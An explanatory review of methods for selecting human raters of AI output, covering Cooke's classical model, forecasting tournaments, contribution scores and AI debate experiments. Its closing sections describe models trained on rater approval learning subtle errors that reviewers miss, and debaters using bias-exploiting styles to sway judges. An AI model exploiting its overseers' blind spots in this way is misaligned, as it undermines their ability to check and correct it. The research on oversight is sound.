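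In 42 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the midpoint of the scrambled panels' averages. Luck alone would produce that result in about half the studies. In 20 studies, the real average was higher than 95% of the scrambled ones, which luck would produce in only two or three. Cooke's 2022 update repeated the test on 58 studies with 615 experts and reached similar results. He estimates that luck could still explain the differences in a fifth to a quarter of the studies, in which case the weights would be rewarding luck.

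The test is strong evidence that people differ consistently in how they answer such questions, but it doesn't show why. Some experts may know more, or they may just habitually give wider ranges. Either quality is useful to a developer that wants well-calibrated probabilities, but a developer that wants someone who will notice a dangerous dose needs an expert who knows more.

### The dispute over equal weights

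Equal weights require no seed questions and often work well, so critics of Cooke's method ask whether it is worth the extra effort. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) questioned whether the method gives experts a reason to be honest about each question and how it performs out-of-sample.

Cooke's guarantee of honesty covers an expert's probabilities averaged over many questions, not each individual answer. Since calibration depends only on the counts, an expert could in principle score well on it with dishonest answers. On 20 questions, the expert could give very wide ranges on 18, with the middle number much too high on nine and much too low on the other nine. Giving one absurdly high range and one absurdly low range on the remaining two would then produce perfect counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1. The information score limits the reward for such answers, and a facilitator who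 interviewed the expert would probably notice them.

Cooke avoids scoring each answer separately because doing so can miss serious errors. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 tosses of an unfamiliar coin. Under a rule like the Brier score, each toss gets the same score whether it lands heads or tails. The total is therefore the same after 50 heads as after 100, although 100 heads would show that the probabilities were badly wrong.

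Clemen checked out-of-sample performance in 14 studies. He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others and tested them on the one he had removed. Performance weights did better in nine of the studies, which could easily be chance. Other researchers later used the same method and found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 studies but not in a set of 40.

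Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights, because it shifts weight towards whoever answered the removed question worst. Suppose one expert always gives heads an 80% chance and another always gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and together they give heads 50%. If the analyst removes one tails, the remaining tosses are four times as likely under the first expert's probabilities, so that expert gets 80% of the weight. The combination then gives heads 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and the removed tails only 32%. If the analyst removes a heads instead, the combination gives that heads only 32%.

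The problem is real, but the example exaggerates it by assuming exactly equal numbers of heads and tails. If the analyst scores each toss separately, removing one toss at a time gives a fair result on average over many random sequences. This doesn't fully apply to Cooke's calibration score, which depends on all the questions together. It is better to test on more than one question at a time. According to Colson and Cooke, Cooke did this in 2008 with the 13 panels that had at least 16 seed questions. He set the weights on one half of the questions and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves, and performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

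Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe make the more basic objection that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because it is so hard to construct a reliable and valid measure of how much someone knows about a subject. Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, replied that they had ignored a large body of public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, answered that only experiments can settle whether weighting is useful.

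The weights do seem to be meaningful. Both combinations in each comparison used the same experts and questions, and 42 wins out of 49 would be hard to explain otherwise. But every test used seed questions, so the results can't show how well the weights worked on the target questions. Cooke and his co-authors also did most of the analysis themselves, though the data are public and anyone can repeat it.

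A different team tested the classical model in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020). They used predictions that 58 people in eight groups had made about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. Once the surveys were done, 23 of the 58 had calibration scores above 0.05. Performance weights improved some of the groups' combined answers, but Hemming and colleagues conclude that improvement can't be guaranteed in advance. They see testing the experts as the main benefit, because it gives the client evidence for whichever way of combining answers it uses, including equal weights.

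### What the method would need for AI feedback

The method's track record comes from risk analysis, usually with panels of about ten experts who each answered a few dozen questions. Cooke's scores are calculated from probabilities, so using them for AI feedback would require raters to give probabilities, whereas they usually record only which of two chatbot responses is better.

One solution is to ask about quantities. Suppose raters are reviewing computer programs that an AI model has written. Each rater could estimate what percentage of 1,000 hidden test cases a program will pass, giving 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The developer would get the answers to the seed questions by running programs that it can test. The target questions would be about programs for which no good tests exist. Questions with small whole numbers as answers, such as how many errors a paragraph contains, would work less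 well. Hanea and Nane explain that an expert whose best estimate is 1 can hardly give a sensible 5% quantile, because the only lower number is 0.

Raters could also give the probability that one response is better. Suppose two raters with weights of 74% and 26% put the probability that response A is better at 80% and 60%. Their weighted average is about 75%, and the developer could train the reward model towards that figure instead of the label "A is better". Cooke proposed a version of his scores for such questions in 1991, but Hanea and Nane report that analysts have rarely used it and that it needs many more seed questions.

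If a well-calibrated rater says "90%" on 20 comparisons, about 18 of the preferred responses should be better. But such a rater will still get 16 or fewer right 13% of the time, so a score of 16 is only weak evidence of overconfidence. The developer would need a similar number of questions for each of "60%", "70%" and "80%". It also shouldn't score these questions together with questions about quantities.

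The seed questions would have to come from the same field as the target questions. Colson and Cooke warn against general knowledge questions, on which experts do no better than other people. For raters who judge advice about heart drugs, a good seed question might ask what share of patients had a certain side effect in a trial whose results are about to come out. Unpublished results also suit AI feedback because neither a rater nor a chatbot can look up the answer.

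Calibration questions should also have the same format as the judgments raters will give. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which experts who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how two quantities were related. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that raters who give good ranges for test results will also give good probabilities about which of two essays is better.

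Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for up to 35 target questions. That is much less of a burden for a rater who will label thousands of items than for a panel that meets once. Interviews would be harder to scale up. Most of the experts in the 33 studies answered in person, with someone there to explain the probabilities. Panels that answered remotely for the World Health Organization did worse, possibly for that reason. Raters mostly work alone at home, so they may have the same problem.

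A developer would probably also want a lower cut-off than the one that scores best on the seed questions. Giving all the weight to one or two people may be fine for estimating damage to fisheries, but a chatbot trained that way would learn their blind spots. Cooke's option of including everyone wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because one rater's calibration score can be thousands of times another's. The developer could instead use the test only to drop raters with very low scores and weight the rest equally, which would also avoid relying on small differences that ten or twenty questions can't measure.

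## What forecasting tournaments show about finding good judges

Researchers have been able to test Cooke's weights only on seed questions. In a *forecasting tournament*, people compete to predict events such as elections and wars, and the organizers usually learn the answers within months. They can then check which way of choosing people would have found the best judges on later questions. Tournaments also provide far more data, with thousands of people and hundreds of questions, compared with about ten of each in a typical Cooke study.

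### How a tournament scores its forecasters

The best-known tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, had five academic teams compete to produce the most accurate forecasts. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions. The organizers chose questions for which a reasonable probability estimate would lie between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament.

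IARPA scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* uses the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would still rule Syria at the end of 2016. Suppose a forecaster said there was a 60% chance that he would and a 40% chance that he wouldn't. Assad stayed in power, so the score is:

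(0.60 − 1)² + (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32

If Assad had fallen, it would have been 0.72. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5.

Under this rule, exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 60% and says so can expect a score of 0.48 (0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72). If the same person says 90% to look decisive, the expected score worsens to 0.66, because the 40% chance of being badly wrong outweighs the gain from being confidently right.

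Raw scores would favour people who picked easy questions or waited until the outcome was nearly clear. The Good Judgment Project therefore scored each forecast every day until the forecaster changed it or the question closed. It filled in the median score of comparable forecasters for questions someone skipped and for the days before their first forecast, so skipping a hard question neither helped nor hurt them.

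### Whether the best forecasters stayed the best

Each season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. At the end of a season, the project invited the top 2% of forecasters to become *superforecasters*, who worked together in elite teams the next season.

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that superforecasters, the top 2% on one season's results, stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions on many topics. Picking people on one season's results will include some who were merely lucky, and their scores should then slip back towards the average, but the paper found no such slip in either of two years.

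Forecasters' rankings in general were much less stable. Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between people's ranks in one season and the next. If skill scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.44, they would average about 1.1 standard deviations above it the next season (2.4 × 0.44), ahead of roughly 85% of forecasters but well short of the top 2%.

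So something besides selection was probably helping the superforecasters. They had capable teammates, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that members of the elite teams were more likely than others to share news and question one another. Mellers and colleagues call superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created". *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits the project's success to training, teamwork and better ways of combining forecasts, as well as to finding talent. A company that picks its best raters and has them work alone should expect them to remain good, but not to repeat the superforecasters' results.

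The choice of score also matters. Some forecasters traded in prediction markets, where the project ranked them by earnings instead of Brier scores. Those rankings correlated at only 0.25 and 0.18 from one season to the next.

### The three methods tested on the same people

Atanasov and Himmelstein compared more than 40 ways to identify skilled forecasters, which they sorted into five categories:

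- accuracy on past questions
- agreement with other forecasters
- behaviour, such as how often people revise their forecasts
- disposition, which covers psychological tests of reasoning, thinking style and personality
- expertise, which covers knowledge tests, degrees, publications and people's ratings of themselves

Developers can choose raters by performance, agreement or traits. Accuracy is a measure of performance, while disposition and expertise are mostly traits. Behaviour provides further information, but few developers seem to use it.

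Atanasov and Himmelstein began by collecting 89 correlations between measures of forecasters and their accuracy from 16 earlier papers. The median was 0.23, or 0.20 without the measures based on past accuracy. Those papers covered different people and questions, which makes it hard to rank the measures. For a fairer comparison, they took 515 people from the Good Judgment Project who had worked alone and made at least two forecasts on each of ten or more questions. They split each person's questions at random into two halves. The in-sample figures below compare a measure with accuracy on the same half, and the out-of-sample figures compare it with accuracy on the other half. A positive number means people with more of the measured quality were more accurate.

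| Measure | Category | In-sample | Out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy (adjusted Brier score) | Accuracy | – | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the consensus, all forecasts | Agreement | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Closeness to the consensus, first forecasts only | Agreement | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Revising forecasts in small steps | Behaviour | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Revising forecasts often | Behaviour | 0.31 | 0.32 |
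| Confident first forecasts | Behaviour | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Reasoning tests | Disposition | – | 0.27 |
| Open-minded thinking (questionnaire) | Disposition | – | 0.10 |
| Political knowledge test | Expertise | – | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | Expertise | – | about 0 |
| Self-rated expertise | Expertise | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Tests and degrees each have only one figure because they don't depend on which half of the questions someone answered. Past accuracy accounts for 55% of the differences in accuracy, closeness to the consensus for 36% and reasoning tests for 7%. These shares are the squares of the correlations.

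Agreement did very well for a measure that uses no outcomes. Even the version based only on first forecasts, which organizers can calculate as soon as several people have answered, easily beat every psychological test. But the setting was favourable. The forecasters were competing on accuracy and could see their Brier scores, so they had no reason to copy the crowd unless they thought it was right. The consensus also gave extra weight to recent forecasts and to people who updated often. Raters who share a bias, or who earn more for matching their colleagues, would produce a less trustworthy consensus.

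The most accurate forecasters revised their views often and by small amounts, but telling people to revise more wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate. Raters who label each comparison only once also leave no revisions to study. Written explanations may be more useful for choosing raters. In two earlier studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, forecasters who explained their reasoning using similar past cases tended to be more accurate (correlations of 0.18 and 0.32), as did those who considered opposing arguments (0.20 and 0.28). People who answered more questions were somewhat less accurate (−0.25), which could be a concern for projects that pay by the item.

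Among the psychological tests, only those with right and wrong answers were much help. Two free ones, a short numeracy test and a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, predicted accuracy as well on their own as when combined with two commercial tests. Questionnaires about thinking style predicted accuracy poorly. In an earlier study of political experts, Tetlock had found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who see everything through one big idea. In the tournament, the fox–hedgehog questionnaire had a correlation of 0.08 with accuracy, too small to be statistically significant. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that such questionnaires stop working once people learn which answers look good, and someone applying for paid work has a reason to learn them.

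People's ratings of their own expertise were consistent between the two halves (a correlation of 0.97) but had no relationship with accuracy. Credentials also predicted accuracy poorly in the earlier papers. Doctors who had worked on a clinical trial were slightly worse than outside doctors at predicting its results, though the difference wasn't significant. In two studies, a measure of scientists' publications and citations had correlations of 0 and 0.15 with accuracy.

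The figure for advanced degrees is weak evidence about relevant training, because the degree could be in any subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* provides a closer comparison. In 2022, the institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, so neither a proven record in general forecasting nor knowledge of the subject gave an overall advantage.

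### Using agreement and past accuracy together

A measure can predict accuracy well on its own but add nothing when combined with other measures. Atanasov and Himmelstein tested for this with *LASSO regression*, a method that drops a measure unless it improves the predictions enough to justify the added complexity. They ran it twice, swapping the two halves of the questions between runs.

Without outcomes, the model relied mainly on closeness to the consensus. It also gave some weight to confident first forecasts, frequent and small revisions, and reasoning tests, but dropped political knowledge, degrees and self-rated expertise. When the model also included people's accuracy on the other half of the questions, it still gave their closeness to the consensus on the questions being predicted about as much weight as the two main measures of past accuracy combined.

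An AI developer could do something similar by scoring raters on questions with known answers and measuring how much they agree on the target questions. The developer would learn from the known-answer scores whether raters who agree tend to be right, and could then use agreement to see how each rater is doing on the actual work.

In both versions, the model favoured people who were close to the consensus but relatively confident. Averaging many forecasts tends to pull the result towards 50%, so the best forecasters may have been right to give more extreme probabilities than the consensus. Atanasov and Himmelstein had already made the consensus more extreme, and they point out that with a stronger adjustment, measuring confidence might not have improved the model's predictions.

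### How many results it takes to know someone's skill

On the first day of a tournament, organizers have no record of forecasters' accuracy and can judge them only by their traits. That changed quickly in IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. One of its research teams, which included Atanasov and Himmelstein, tested forecasters' reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge before they started. In the 2018 season, these traits, along with age, gender and education, explained about 14% of the variation in accuracy among volunteers.

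As questions closed, the team then added each person's past performance to its measures and predicted accuracy on the last 108 of the season's 188 questions. Once 20 questions had closed, past performance already predicted accuracy better than traits did. With 80 closed, all the measures together explained 57% of the differences in accuracy when the score adjusted for when people made their forecasts and how much each question revealed about skill, and 34% with a simpler score.

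The figure of 20 questions counts all questions that had closed, whether or not a given person had answered them. The volunteers in 2018 answered about 14 of the 188 questions on average. "Past performance" also included how active people were, and until about 40 questions had closed, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted their later accuracy better than their past accuracy did. In the 2019 season, the forecasters were paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk who all had to make at least five forecasts per session. Their activity varied less, and past accuracy was the best predictor from the first check, at 20 questions.

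In both seasons, weighting people by predicted skill made the combined forecasts more accurate than weighting everyone equally. But the improvement in 2018 was only 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations, and adding past accuracy to weights based on traits gained at most another 0.02. Adding past accuracy helped more in 2019, though more elaborate ways of scoring it brought no further benefit. A team that wants a good average may therefore need only a rough measure of skill.

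### A one-hour test

Waiting nine months to find good judges is impractical for most projects. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour alternative that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. Some tasks test whether people revise a probability correctly after new evidence, and another tests for *denominator neglect*, the mistake of treating 9 chances in 100 as better than 1 in 10. The tasks about evidence and base rates (how common something is to begin with) helped predict accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

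The forecasting questions cover quantities such as prices and percentages. For each question, people give five numbers in increasing order to show how likely they think different values are, much as Cooke's experts give three. People can finish the test in an hour, but nobody can score their forecasts until the outcomes are known.

Differences in test scores account for 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. This does not mean that high scorers are right 75% of the time.

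To develop and check the test, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues followed 1,194 people through seven weekly rounds. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* describes their plan, registered in advance, to use answers from rounds 2, 4 and 6 to predict accuracy in rounds 1 and 7. This is an out-of-sample check, but the forecasts it predicts are of the same kind as those in the test, and people made them within a few weeks of each other. It doesn't show whether a high scorer would be good at spotting a flaw in a chatbot's legal argument.

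The reasoning tests can help identify good forecasters before the outcomes are known. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, found that scores on the full set had a correlation of 0.67 with accuracy among the same 1,194 people, or about 45% of the variance. In an earlier pilot with 170 people, the full set took about 103 minutes and had a correlation of 0.70, while a 17-minute selection had a correlation of 0.61.

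These correlations are much higher than the 0.27 for reasoning tests in the Good Judgment Project. Restriction of range is probably part of the reason, since the project's data came from volunteers who had kept forecasting, while the pilot recruited on Facebook. The new set also has more tests, and its range questions seem to measure skill more consistently than questions that ask for a single probability. In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed one of the added tests, the Coherence Forecasting Scale, to measure how well people apply the rules of probability. In one study that Atanasov and Himmelstein cite, the scale's 18-question version correlated at 0.50 with accuracy.

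Merkle and colleagues found that most of the reasoning tests reveal more about weak forecasters than strong ones, as do proxy scores. The top 20% on the complete one-hour test forecast about as accurately as established superforecasters. But only two thirds of the superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an employer using that as its pass mark would have rejected the other third.

### Choosing a group instead of individuals

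The people with the best individual scores don't necessarily make the best group. In 2014, Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick used the term *select crowd* for a small group of people chosen for their ability, whose answers are averaged. This is meant to keep the benefit of averaging without including everyone's mistakes.

Suppose people estimate a percentage, and each person's error has two parts: one that the whole group shares and one that is their own. Averaging the answers of n people reduces only the second part:

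typical error of the average = √(shared error² + individual error² / n)

| Who answers | Shared error | Individual error | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 people | 10 | 20 | 10.2 |
| The best person | 6 | 12 | 13.4 |
| The best five | 6 | 12 | 8.0 |
| Five steadier people with the usual bias | 10 | 12 | 11.3 |

The best five do better than both the full crowd and the best individual. In the last row, the selected people are less erratic but just as biased as everyone else, and their average is worse than the full crowd's. A select crowd works well only if the test selects people with less of the shared error, or if the full crowd is so small that individual errors still matter.

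The superforecaster teams are a large-scale example of select crowds. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite later work suggesting that the skill of the people in a crowd may matter more than how organizers collect and combine their forecasts.

In 2015, David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed a more direct way to choose a group. A person's *contribution score* is the crowd's average Brier score without them minus its average score with them, so a positive score means they make the crowd more accurate. In this example, three people forecast two events, and only the first event happens.

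| Forecaster | Event that happened | Event that didn't | Own Brier score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 0.37 | −0.006 |
| B | 90% | 60% | 0.37 | −0.006 |
| C | 40% | 20% | 0.40 | +0.081 |

C is the least accurate of the three but the only one whose forecasts improve the average. A and B make the same forecasts, so removing one of them loses no information and gives C more influence on the second event, where C was right. A filter that drops judges who disagree with the others would probably have removed C.

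According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, crowd forecasts have become more accurate both when people were weighted by their contributions and when only the helpful ones were kept. A small group of top contributors can match or beat a much larger crowd, and finding them takes relatively little past data. Contribution scores could suit AI feedback well because they reward a rater who catches mistakes that the others miss. But they depend on outcomes, so a developer could calculate them only on questions with known answers, and each question would need enough raters to form a crowd.

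### Differences between forecasting and labelling

Over a season, forecasters in the Good Judgment Project could see from the leaderboard whether their approach was working and correct it if it wasn't. Raters get no such feedback on target questions, so a mistake they all make can persist for as long as the project does. This probably makes agreement a less reliable guide for labels than it was for forecasts. Showing raters the answers to some known-answer questions would give them similar feedback, but the developer couldn't then use those questions to retest those raters.

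Forecasters also give probabilities, so organizers can see who is confident without being overconfident. Raters usually just pick the better answer, so someone who thinks answer A is 51% likely to be better gives the same label as someone who is 99% sure. Asking raters for probabilities would take longer, and people with no practice may use the numbers inconsistently.

Tournaments need so many questions partly because a sound forecast can turn out wrong through bad luck. Luck has little effect on most factual labels, so each factual question with a known answer should reveal more about a rater's skill than a typical forecast does.

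Most tournament forecasters were volunteers with an interest in world events, whereas raters work for pay. The 2019 season of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition suggests that this difference matters less than one might expect. Among its paid workers, accuracy on one set of questions correlated at 0.54 with accuracy on another, compared with 0.36 among the previous season's volunteers. Reasoning tests still helped predict accuracy. Education had helped predict it a little among the volunteers but had almost no relationship with it among the paid workers.

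## Whether skill on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones

A developer that picks raters using questions with known answers assumes their skill will carry over to questions whose answers can't be checked. That is a bigger assumption than forecasting tournament organizers make when they pick forecasters on questions about world events and then ask them more of the same. Whatever makes the uncheckable questions hard to answer may also make it hard to judge answers to them. For example, a programmer who finds the bug in a 20-line test program could still miss one in a system of 20,000 lines.

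### From superforecasters to superjudges

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, raised this problem for a proposed training method called *debate*. Two AI models argue for different answers to a question, and a person reads the exchange and picks the winner. The hope is that false claims are easier to expose than to defend, so that people can judge questions they couldn't answer alone. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would help a judge who changes their mind when a debater points out a mistake, but could mislead one who accepts any argument that suits their prejudices. They thought there might be a threshold of ability above which debate works and below which it fails, but called this only an intuition.

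Irving and Askell hoped that a programme like the Good Judgment Project's search for superforecasters could find, train or assemble "superjudges". They suggested comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time to think, or known experts. Comparing people with other judges is choosing by agreement, and using experts' verdicts as an answer key is a known-answer test. Extra time can correct hasty mistakes, but not a false belief that hasty and patient people share. Irving and Askell hoped for a filter that needs an answer key only when researchers test it, and warned that good filters might not exist.

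Irving and Askell also asked whether judging ability generalizes from one subject to another. If people who judge legal arguments well are no better than anyone else at judging medical ones, a developer has little reason to trust them on new questions from a very capable AI. Irving and Askell distinguish judging ability from knowledge. A knack for noticing contradictions might help someone judge both legal and medical arguments, even though knowing a lot of law won't help with the medical ones.

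Irving and Askell planned to begin with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges don't. In one game, two players saw a photo of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was, with one of them lying. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew on the hidden photo and, at the end, one pixel from each player. The honest player usually won in informal games. But in a debate between experts in theoretical computer science, the layperson judging it misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell fixed this in a second debate by letting a judge ask questions throughout. A person's success as a judge can therefore depend on the format as well as their ability.

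### Judges with different beliefs

Later experiments often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Ordinary feedback on chatbots is closer to consultancy, because nobody argues the other side.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate and consultancy on factual claims about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people and chose as judges 34 with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. The judges completed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. In each session, they said whether they thought the claim was true, once before hearing from the AI and once after. In consultancy, the AI argued for the correct answer about half the time.

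| Judges' general beliefs | Accuracy before debate | After debate | Accuracy before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Before they heard from the AI, people with mainstream, well-founded general beliefs were 2 to 4 points better than the other group at judging specific claims, a smaller lead than a developer might expect. Debate helped both groups about equally. After consultancy, the mainstream group was 8 points behind, although chance could explain that gap once the analysis allowed for differences between individuals.

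The judges had particular trouble keeping a correct answer when the AI consultant argued against it. Those who started out right stayed right only 49% of the time (40% in the mainstream group and 61% among the sceptics). Testing raters on factual questions without any AI involved would not reveal this weakness, even though raters spend their working day reading AI output.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements and recruited 507 people across five experiments. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it little (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The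 debate group started low partly because the study deliberately included people with false beliefs, and 57.6% is only a little better than guessing.

In a study by Carro and colleagues, some participants read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even a clear improvement would have shown only that people can apply what they learn to a related claim. To find out whether judging skill carries over, researchers would have to pick the best judges on one subject and test them on another. Carro and colleagues couldn't do this because each person judged only one debate or consultancy.

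Judges also differ in how easily presentation sways them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one AI debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a style designed to exploit a common bias. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side accused the real culprit.

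When asked after giving their verdicts, 30% of the people who saw such a debate correctly identified the side with the biased style. Those people had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting manipulation might be a skill worth testing for, but people who had already rejected a side may have been more likely to call it biased. People whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They could have had a better method, or the physical evidence could have been clear in their cases.

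### What predicts good judgement of an AI's answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) looked for traits that predict who judges AI answers well. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from a chatbot. The chatbot's own answers were right 75% of the time. People using it were right 71% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always accepting its answer.

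A numeracy test had a correlation of 0.25 with accuracy and a test of logical deduction 0.15, while two other reasoning tests had no significant relationship with it. These figures look poor beside the correlation of 0.67 between reasoning tests and forecasting accuracy in the study of 1,194 forecasters. But four questions measure a person's accuracy very badly. Suppose people's true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. Luck on four questions adds a spread of about 23 points, so even a perfect measure of ability would correlate with the scores at only about 0.4:

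10 / √(10² + 23²) ≈ 0.40

The second study avoided this problem by giving 106 freelancers 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right. Half of the freelancers received a list of AI-written suggestions for what to look up. Those with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without were right 74% of the time. The AI's answers were again right 75% of the time.

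Performance was not significantly related to medical, legal or invented-language experience. This is weak evidence against expertise helping within its own field, because the analysis tested for an advantage across all the questions. A lawyer who did well on the legal questions could have done badly on those about surgery and Lojban. The result does suggest that experience in one of these fields doesn't make someone a much better judge in general, which is what one would expect from Irving and Askell's distinction between knowledge and judgement.

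The freelancers' scores were also similar, with a standard deviation of 6 points in the group with suggestions and 4 points in the other. On 48 questions, luck alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 6 points (√(0.74 × 0.26 / 48) ≈ 0.063), so the scores give little evidence of lasting differences in skill.

Recchia and colleagues also had ten people answer the same questions without seeing the AI's answers. They also averaged 73%, but with a standard deviation of 12 points. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. The group was tiny, and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random, but this pattern is what we would expect if seeing an AI's answer moves both strong and weak participants' accuracy towards the AI's. In that case, a developer could use a test without AI help to find someone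 excellent at researching answers, then lose most of the benefit by having that person review AI answers.

A developer could instead test raters on AI answers, some of them wrong, but an overall score wouldn't show how well raters catch errors. If 75% of the answers are right, a rater who approves everything scores 75% without catching a single error. The developer should score raters separately on the wrong answers, where their judgement can improve on the AI's.

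### Short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts

Some target questions are uncheckable only because their answers lie far in the future. For these, a developer could test people on forecasts for the next few years and trust the most accurate forecasters on questions about the next few decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk offers some evidence of how well this works.

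The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on the questions resolved by mid-2025, so those results give no reason to prefer either group's estimate for 2100.

Short-run results would often be weak evidence about such estimates even if one group had been more accurate. If the risk is spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, an estimate of 3% implies about a 0.12% chance of extinction in the first three years, and an estimate of 0.38% implies about 0.015%. Both groups would have expected no extinction by 2025, so someone who began by giving the two estimates equal credence should now give the lower one 50.03%.

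Other short-run questions could be more informative, but only if the two sides disagree about them for the same reasons they disagree about 2100. A question about the next two years of AI progress is relevant to the dispute if one side expects AI to improve quickly and the other doesn't. It has very little relevance if they agree about progress but disagree about whether people could keep control of a very capable system.

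An AI developer can quickly learn whether a program passes its tests, but may wait years to learn whether its design was sound. If raters predict the test results well, the developer would still need some evidence that this skill helps them judge the design.

### Training changes the errors that raters face

Known-answer questions usually contain ordinary errors that someone planted or an earlier model made. But once a model trains on raters' labels, its remaining errors are increasingly ones the raters miss.

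Suppose a model makes 100 errors in a batch of answers. Of these, 80 are plain, such as a wrong date, and 20 are subtle, such as a plausible legal argument that doesn't hold. Rater A catches 90% of the plain errors and 20% of the subtle ones. Rater B knows the subject better but is less careful, and catches 60% of each kind. On a test with this mix of errors, A catches 76% and B catches 60%, so the developer hires A. The next table shows what would happen with each rater if every round of training removed exactly the errors the rater caught.

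| Rounds of training | Errors left with A | Share of them A would catch | Errors left with B | Share of them B would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 76% | 100 | 60% |
| 1 | 24 | 43% | 40 | 60% |
| 2 | 13.6 | 24% | 16 | 60% |
| 3 | 10.3 | 21% | 6.4 | 60% |

A is the better choice for the first two rounds and the worse one from the third. The test measured A's skill correctly, but training soon changed the mix of errors. After two rounds of training on A's feedback, 94% of the remaining errors are subtle. The example makes A look better than it should, because it assumes that training only removes errors. RLHF also rewards wrong answers that raters prefer, so the model can learn to make more subtle errors than it did at the start.

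In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training AI systems that do safety research on human approval would likely concentrate their errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. They add that an AI's mistakes may differ from human ones, so experience of checking colleagues' work may not prepare reviewers for them. They think carefully selecting and training judges would improve the feedback, but probably not enough, because even the best people's judgement is limited.

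Their paper offers an argument rather than measurements, but related experiments support parts of it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined AI judges that look for solutions that reach the right answer without the reasoning the problem is meant to test. The judges tended to miss such solutions on problems they couldn't solve themselves, so most of their remaining errors were misses rather than false alarms. The same could well be true of people, though the study didn't test them.

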